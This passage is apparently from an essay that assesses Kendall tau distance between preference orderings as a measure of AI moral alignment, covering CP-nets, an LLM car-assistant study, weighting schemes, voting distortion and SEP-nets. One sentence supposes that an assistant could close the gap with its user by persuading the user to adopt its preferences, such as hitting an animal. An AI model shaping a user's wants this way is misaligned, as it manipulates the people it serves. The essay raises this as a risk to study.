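- If the decision must match the ethical optimum exactly, the driver gets aBC, two worsening flips below the favourite.
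- If it may differ on one feature, the driver gets an outcome one flip below the favourite.
- If it may differ on two, the driver gets the favourite, ABc, and loses nothing.

A small loss could therefore mean that ethical conduct requires little sacrifice, or that the thresholds could be met with little ethical conduct. Distinguishing between the two would require knowing how much closer the decisions came to the ethical optimum.

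### The same measure on language models

The procedure needs both orderings in the same form. Rossi and Mattei list this as an open problem, because an agent may learn its goals from data while its ethical limits are given as rules. A language model has no CP-net, so researchers have to reconstruct its ordering from its answers. Karnysheva, Drescher and Klakow (2025) did this for a car's voice assistant in *Implementing Rational Choice Functions with LLMs and Measuring Their Alignment*. They compared the models' orderings with a user's preferences rather than with ethical priorities, but the measurement is the same.

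An assistant is partially aligned with a user if it shares all of the user's strict preferences between options, and fully aligned if it is also indifferent wherever the user is. Partial alignment is measured by the proportion of the user's strict preferences that the assistant shares, and full alignment by Kendall tau distance, with a penalty of p = 0.5 for each pair tied in only one of the two rankings.

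In one example, a user who wants protection from rain likes a raincoat and an umbrella equally, prefers both to a jacket, and prefers the jacket to a laptop or keys, which are equally useless. That makes 8 strict preferences and 2 ties. One assistant ranks the raincoat and the umbrella equally, above the other three objects, which it also ties. It shares 6 of the user's 8 strict preferences and turns the other 2 into ties. Another assistant ranks the objects in the order raincoat, umbrella, jacket, laptop, keys. It shares all 8 strict preferences but breaks both ties. Each assistant is at distance 2 × 0.5 = 1 from the user, although only the second is partially aligned.

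The study itself covered 40 objects that people might have in a car and 23 contexts, such as a destination and its weather. For each context, a model user sorted the objects into at most four groups of equal relevance. The researchers tested GPT-4, Gemini Pro and Llama 2, all in versions from 2023, so the scores say little about current systems. They built each model's ordering in several ways:

- Pairwise-Score asks the model about every pair of objects, in both orders of presentation. An object gets one point for each object it beats and half a point for each tie.
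- Pairwise-SCC asks the same questions but resolves contradictions by tying objects. If the model prefers the umbrella to the jacket, the jacket to the keys and the keys to the umbrella, all three end up tied.
- Pointwise asks the model to rate each object separately.

In another method, the models had to rank all 40 objects at once, but GPT-4 produced a valid ranking in only 7 of the 23 contexts, Gemini in 2 and Llama 2 in none.

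| Method | Measure | GPT-4 | Gemini | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise-Score | Strict preferences shared | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| Pairwise-Score | Kendall tau distance | 241.5 | 253.5 | 254.1 |
| Pairwise-SCC | Strict preferences shared | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Pairwise-SCC | Kendall tau distance | 170.7 | 167.4 | 176.9 |
| Pointwise | Strict preferences shared | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Pointwise | Kendall tau distance | 191.6 | 208.0 | 182.1 |

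Pairwise-Score shares the most strict preferences, but Pairwise-SCC has the smallest distance for every model. Karnysheva and colleagues recommend Pairwise-Score where partial alignment is enough and Pairwise-SCC where full alignment matters.

That second recommendation looks doubtful given how Pairwise-SCC gets its low distances. With Llama 2, it produced an average of 1.04 groups per context, which means it tied all 40 objects in 22 of the 23 contexts. The resulting assistant had practically no preferences, yet its distance from the user was 176.9, and the best result in the study, 167.4, is only about 5% lower.

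The distances are hard to interpret because the researchers did not normalise them. They give an upper limit of 40² = 1,600 pairs, but this counts every pair twice and pairs each object with itself. Forty objects make 780 pairs. They also report that an assistant with the user's preferences reversed would score 568 on average. If that score came only from reversed strict preferences, tying everything would score half of it, 284, which doesn't fit Llama 2's 176.9. The numbers do fit if the user has about 354 strict preferences and 426 ties per context. Tying everything would then score 354 × 0.5 = 177. Reversing every strict preference and breaking every tie would score 354 + 426 × 0.5 = 567, so the reported 568 is probably this worst case.

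On those figures, an assistant that shared all the user's strict preferences but broke all the ties would be at distance 426 × 0.5 = 213. It would never recommend a less relevant object over a more relevant one, yet it would be further from the user than an assistant that rated all objects equally relevant, even an umbrella and a laptop in the rain. Changing the penalty p to any other positive value would not reverse this order, because the two distances are 426p and 354p.

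## Can a distance between rankings capture moral alignment?

Kendall tau distance has some clear advantages as a measure of moral alignment. People only have to say what hitting an animal is worse than, not rate how bad it is on a numerical scale. Anyone who doubts a score can inspect the discordant pairs. At distance zero, the agent agrees with the ethical priorities on every pair of listed options.

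Values between 0 and 1 also have a concrete meaning. Baldiga and Green (2010), in *Choice-based Measures of Conflict in Preferences*, define the distance between two rankings as the probability that their top options differ in a randomly drawn set. If the set is always a pair, this probability is the normalised Kendall tau distance. An agent whose ranking is 0.05 from the ethical priorities would therefore choose wrongly from one random pair in twenty, on average. How much these errors matter depends on which pairs they involve.

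### One grave wrong among many options

Suppose the ethical order is a, b, c, d, where the first three options are acceptable and d is a grave wrong. One agent ranks them d, a, b, c and another ranks them c, b, a, d. Each reverses three of the six pairs, so both are at distance 0.5 from the ethical order. If all four options are available, the first agent chooses d, the grave wrong, and the second chooses c, which is acceptable.

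Longer lists make this worse. Moving the worst of n options to the top reverses n − 1 of the n(n−1)/2 pairs, so the distance is 2/n. With 100 options the distance is only 0.02, because a random pair includes the grave wrong only 2% of the time. But an agent with this ranking that chooses from random sets of k options will choose the grave wrong in k/n of them, and if all 100 options are available it will choose it every time.

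CP-nets restrict such moves. If the dependencies form no cycle, at least one feature has no parents, so a driver who puts abc on top must prefer "no" on that feature in every outcome, which reverses many pairs. But a driver's favourite can also change with fewer reversals. Suppose the ethical priorities are to arrive fast (A), ride smoothly (B) and avoid the animal (C), and the driver agrees except when the trip is both fast and smooth, in which case the driver prefers to hit the animal. The driver's favourite is then ABc. Only one table row differs, so O-CPD is 1/28, or 0.036. The exact distance is 2.5/22, or 0.114, which comes from one discordant pair and three pairs that only the driver orders. With ten features, and an exception that applies only when the other nine wishes are met, the exact distance falls to 0.004.

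In Loreggia and colleagues' procedure, the second threshold tests the decision, but only when the ordering fails the first threshold. An ordering at distance 0.036 would pass almost any first threshold, so the decision would not be tested. An agent could test every decision, but then the moral assessment would depend mostly on the measure used for decisions, and the distance between the orderings would add little.

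Another remedy is to weight the pairs. Kumar and Vassilvitskii (2010), in *Generalized Distances between Rankings*, wanted a distance for search results in which some mistakes count more than others. They allow three kinds of weight:

- Each option can have a weight, and a discordant pair counts as the product of its two options' weights.
- Each position can have a weight, so that changes near the top cost more.
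- Each pair can count in proportion to how different its two options are, so that swapping near-duplicates costs little.

Weighting the options solves the four-option problem. If d has weight 10 and the others have weight 1, the ranking d, a, b, c is at distance 30 out of a possible 33, and c, b, a, d is at distance 3. In longer lists the weight has to be much larger. With 100 options, d needs 49 times the weight of each other option for a move to the top to produce half the maximum distance.

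Weighting positions makes matters worse here, although it seems natural because an agent acts on the top of its list. Suppose a swap of the top two options has a weight of 1/2, the next swap down 1/4 and the last 1/8, as in an example from *The General Stability of Ranking* (2026). Kumar and Vassilvitskii's formula then puts d, a, b, c at distance 0.26 and c, b, a, d at 0.89. (Part of the gap comes from a convention that gives full weight to options that have not moved, such as b, but the first ranking would still be closer if b had a weight of 0.25.) Similarly, when the agents choose from sets of three, the first differs from the ethical choice in three of the four sets and the second in all four. Both agents have the wrong option on top, and position alone doesn't show that one of those options is a grave wrong.

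Position weights are also hard to set. *Beyond Pairwise Comparisons in Social Choice* (2019) points out that a list of m options needs m − 1 weights and that there is no obvious way to choose them. Weights on options are easier to justify, but only because someone has already judged how grave each option is.

### How much worse is worse?

Weighting the options requires the kind of numbers that rankings were meant to avoid. Without those numbers, the distance to any other ranking is the same whether the four options do 0, 1, 2 and 3 units of harm or 0, 1, 2 and 1,000, because both cases produce the same ranking.

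If the distance is zero and outcomes are certain, the agent picks the ethically best available option, regardless of how much better it is than the others. If the agent's ranking differs from the ethical one, the distance does not show how much harm results. When outcomes are uncertain, even a distance of zero does not guarantee the right choice, because the order of outcomes c and d does not determine whether a certain c is better than a 1% chance of d.

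In research on voting, "distortion" is the worst-case loss of welfare when a voting rule uses people's rankings but not the strength of their preferences. Procaccia and Rosenschein introduced the term in 2006. In the most studied version, voters and candidates are points in a space, and each voter's loss is their distance from the winner. Suppose candidates A and B are a kilometre apart. Half the voters live next to B and vote for B. The other half live midway between the two and slightly prefer A, so the vote is tied. If the rule picks A, voters are on average 0.75 km from the winner, three times the 0.25 km they would have been from B. A rule that picks B does equally badly when half the voters live next to A and the other half live midway and slightly prefer B.

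No deterministic rule can guarantee better than this factor of 3, and *Deterministic Metric Distortion of Top-2 Voting* (2026) reports that some rules achieve it. For randomized rules, the best possible factor lies between 2.1126 and 2.1441. The upper figure comes from *Improving Randomized Metric Distortion to 2.1441* (Shah, 2026).

These results partly answer the objection, since a loss of at most a factor of three means that rankings carry a good deal of information. But the guarantee depends on costs behaving like distances in a space, and it covers only the choice of a single winner, whereas ethical priorities are a whole ranking. *Metric Distortion of Social Welfare Functions* (2026) shows that rules that return a whole ranking cannot guarantee any limit on the loss without information or assumptions about how much each position matters.

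The same problem arises in training language models on people's comparisons of answers. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) shows that the best possible guarantee is a loss factor of about β/2, where β measures how sharply people's choices respond to differences in utility. The factor grows with β because people who always pick the better answer, however small the difference, reveal which answer they prefer but not by how much. Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a policy to hold up in comparison with any rival, achieves this guarantee. The standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, does worse, and its loss can be unlimited if the compared pairs are not drawn independently.

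### Ethics is supposed to override

Kendall tau distance treats the two rankings alike, although ethical priorities are supposed to override preferences. Suppose a code's only rule is to avoid the animal, all else equal, which orders only 4 of the 28 pairs of outcomes. A driver who prefers A, B and C obeys the code on all four, but also orders 15 pairs that the code leaves unordered. With a penalty of p = 0.5 for each of those 15 pairs, the driver's distance from the code is 7.5/19, or 0.39, even though they never break it. A driver who would rather hit the animal, but otherwise has the same preferences, is at 11.5/19, or 0.61.

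A one-sided count avoids this. The first driver reverses none of the code's four pairs and the second reverses all of them, so they score 0 and 1. Karnysheva and colleagues' measure of partial alignment is one-sided in the same way. This count is no longer a metric, but checking for violations hardly requires one.

Rast's *Perspectival Disagreement* makes the distance one-sided in another way, by weighting differences according to their position in one person's ranking. In the worked figures for its pair-based version, with four options, a discordant pair counts 8, 6 or 4 if its higher option is first, second or third in that person's list. The distance from one person to another can therefore differ from the distance back.

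For the four options, which agent looks better depends on the list from which the distance is measured. Measured from the ethical list, the distance is 18 for d, a, b, c and 22 for c, b, a, d, so the agent that commits the grave wrong looks better. Measured from each agent's own list, the distances are 24 and 22, so the same agent looks slightly worse. The agent's list is probably the better starting point because it determines what the agent will do, but a gap of 24 to 22 is small for the difference between a grave wrong and an acceptable choice.

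Loreggia and colleagues could reply that the distance only has to detect disagreement, and that the procedure around it can give ethics priority. That is reasonable, but their own procedure gives ethics priority only when the distance exceeds the first threshold.

### Whose ranking?

So far we have assumed that someone supplies the ethical order. If a community's members disagree, Kendall tau distance can help build one. The Kemeny rule picks the ranking with the smallest total distance from everyone's rankings. Suppose three people rank three options as a, b, c; b, c, a; and c, a, b. Each of these rankings has a total distance of 4 from the group, and every other ranking has more, so the rule produces a three-way tie. Whichever of the three becomes the ethical order, one person is at a normalized distance of 0 from it and the other two are at 0.67, so each person's measured alignment depends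 on how the tie is broken.

The best compromise also depends on the choices people will face. Suppose four people rank b, a, c, four rank c, a, b, and two rank a, b, c. Six of the ten prefer a to b, six prefer a to c, and six prefer b to c, so the Kemeny rule gives a, b, c. But if all three options are always available, a code that puts a first matches only two people's favourite, while one that puts b or c first matches four. Baldiga and Green would choose the code that is most likely to agree with a random member about a random set of options. Their method matches the Kemeny rule only if the sets are always pairs.

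A designer can also learn the priorities from people's judgements. *When is it acceptable to break the rules?* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2024) describes two such projects. Freedman and colleagues asked participants to judge profiles of kidney patients and used the answers to set weights for deciding who gets a kidney first. In WeBuildAI, people affected by a food donation service built models of their own views, and the models then voted on how to distribute the food. Both methods produce an explicit order that others can inspect, though it reflects the views of whoever took part.

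Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, object to aggregating preferences at all. They argue that the result may not track what is morally acceptable, and that aggregation confuses people's judgements about a particular norm with their preferences all things considered. They propose that the people affected negotiate standards for each role an AI system plays, such as general-purpose assistant. Kendall tau distance could still be useful under this proposal, because a negotiated standard can also take the form of an ordering, and the distance would then measure how far an agent's ranking is from it.

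### Are values preferences at all?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' deeper criticism is that a preference is too "thin" to represent a value, because it puts one option above another and leaves out the reason. Values such as honesty or health are "thick", meaning they describe something as well as recommend it. On this view, people construct their preferences from values and reasons. They evaluate the options by each value separately, weigh the values against each other where they can, and then decide.

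People sometimes cannot weigh their values against each other. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine someone choosing between a democracy, where they risk severe poverty, and a country with material security but no political freedom. Perhaps neither option is better and they are not equally good either. A single utility number cannot express this, but a partial order can, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list CP-nets among the promising alternatives. Incommensurable values are therefore a better argument against numerical utilities than against Loreggia and colleagues' approach.

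Still, a CP-net may leave a pair open because two values are incommensurable, which is a real moral dilemma, or because the stated preferences don't cover it. The driver may have a firm view on whether to arrive late to spare an animal, but the three "all else equal" wishes leave it out. The distance treats both cases the same way.

Rast defends orderings because many value words are comparative. Calling one act braver than another, or one diet healthier, already orders them. He concedes that most values have several dimensions and that a single overall measure tends to average out important information, so he would compare people one dimension at a time. Awad and colleagues add that a model built on preferences need not be utilitarian, since theirs includes rules and agreements as well as consequences. These are good reasons to represent moral judgements as orderings, but they do not show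 that an ordering contains everything that matters, and a distance between two orderings cannot recover reasons that neither includes.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) raises the further problem that people's preferences change as they interact with AI systems. A system can satisfy someone's expressed preferences by respecting them or by shaping what the person comes to want. If an assistant prefers to hit the animal and its user does not, the assistant can bring the distance between their rankings to zero by changing its own ranking or by persuading the user to change theirs. An external code offers some protection, as long as the assistant cannot influence the people who write it.

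### Sen's ranking of rankings

Loreggia, Rossi and their co-authors cite an essay by the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen for the link between preferences and morality. In their account, one decision is more acceptable than another if its effect on others is preferable according to our moral values. But Sen (1974), in *Choice, Ordering and Morality*, proposed ranking whole preference orderings from more to less moral, rather than ranking actions.

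His example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Take three possible players, with these preferences from best to worst:

| Player | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other-regarding | Both cooperate | Only I cooperate | Only I defect | Both defect |
| Assurance | Both cooperate | Only I defect | Both defect | Only I cooperate |
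| Self-interested | Only I defect | Both cooperate | Both defect | Only I cooperate |

Sen ranks the other-regarding preferences highest, the assurance preferences next and the self-interested ones last. If the other-regarding order is the ethical one, Kendall tau distance from it gives the same ranking, with distances of 0, 2 and 3.

Distance from an ethical order is therefore one way to rank orderings morally, and in that sense the proposal is closer to Sen's idea than the citation suggests. Other ways are possible. A fourth player might rank the outcomes "only I cooperate", "both cooperate", "both defect", "only I defect". This player always cooperates, but is at distance 2 from the ethical order, the same as the assurance player, who defects against a defector. Sen's approach allows someone who cares mainly about what people do to rank the fourth player higher.

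### When people think a rule may be broken

Awad, Loreggia, Mattei, Rossi and colleagues later extended CP-nets to model when people find it acceptable to break a rule. They studied the rule "no cutting in line". Most people would let a customer skip the line to replace a dropped spoon, but not to buy a soda. An ordinary CP-net represents only features over which someone has preferences, so it doesn't separately represent the situation or the person's assessment of it.

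The new model, the SEP-net (scenario, evaluation and preference network), has three kinds of variable. Scenario variables describe the situation, such as the place and the reason for cutting in. Evaluation variables record what the person expects to follow, such as how much worse off the last person in line would be. The preference variable is the verdict on whether to allow cutting in. The model represents quick rule-following as a verdict that depends directly on the scenario, and slower deliberation as one that depends on the evaluations.

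In 2020, the researchers recruited 407 people online and kept the data of the 301 who passed attention checks. Each person read about a line at a deli, a bathroom or an airport. There were 25 scenarios across the three places. Participants judged whether cutting in was acceptable and estimated its effects on the person cutting in, the people waiting and everyone together. They also estimated what would happen if everyone felt free to cut in.

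No simple rule explained the answers. The share of people who accepted cutting in varied gradually across scenarios, whereas a strict rule would have produced near-unanimous verdicts. Verdicts correlated most strongly with answers to the question about everyone doing the same, while the benefit to the person cutting in seemed to have no influence.

The researchers tested how well SEP-nets predicted individual verdicts. The simpler version, SEP-Table, sorts people's estimates into four groups by size, looks up the most common verdict in each group, and combines the results roughly by majority vote. SEP-SVM replaces the lookup with support vector machines, a standard classification method. Awad and colleagues report these results in a 2025 summary. F1 combines missed cases and false alarms into one score.

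| Model | Accuracy | F1 | Training time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEP-Table | 0.787 | 0.733 | 22 |
| XGBoost | 0.787 | 0.731 | 109 |
| SEP-SVM | 0.783 | 0.722 | 259 |
| Random forest | 0.765 | 0.712 | 303 |
| Single support vector machine | 0.712 | 0.649 | 6,157 |

SEP-Table performs about as well as XGBoost, a widely used method that combines many decision trees. Their F1 scores differ by 0.002, while each varies by about 0.04 between test runs. The 2024 paper describes the SEP-nets as slightly better than XGBoost, but the researchers left the competing models at their default settings. SEP-Table's advantages are that it trains quickly and people can read its tables. However, it fits a separate lookup for each place and reason, so it can't make predictions for a reason that nobody in the study judged.

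SEP-nets do not yet have a distance measure, and Awad and colleagues leave one to future work in their 2022 preprint. Kendall tau distance cannot be applied directly, because an outcome in a SEP-net includes the person's estimates, and each person orders only the outcomes that match their own estimates. Two people with different estimates therefore order different pairs. With p = 0.5, their distance is 0.5 whether they agree on every verdict or on none. If only the verdicts are compared, the distance is the share of scenarios on which the two people disagree. Even then, it would measure alignment with what people accept, which may differ from what is right. For that reason, Awad and colleagues call their work descriptive ethics.
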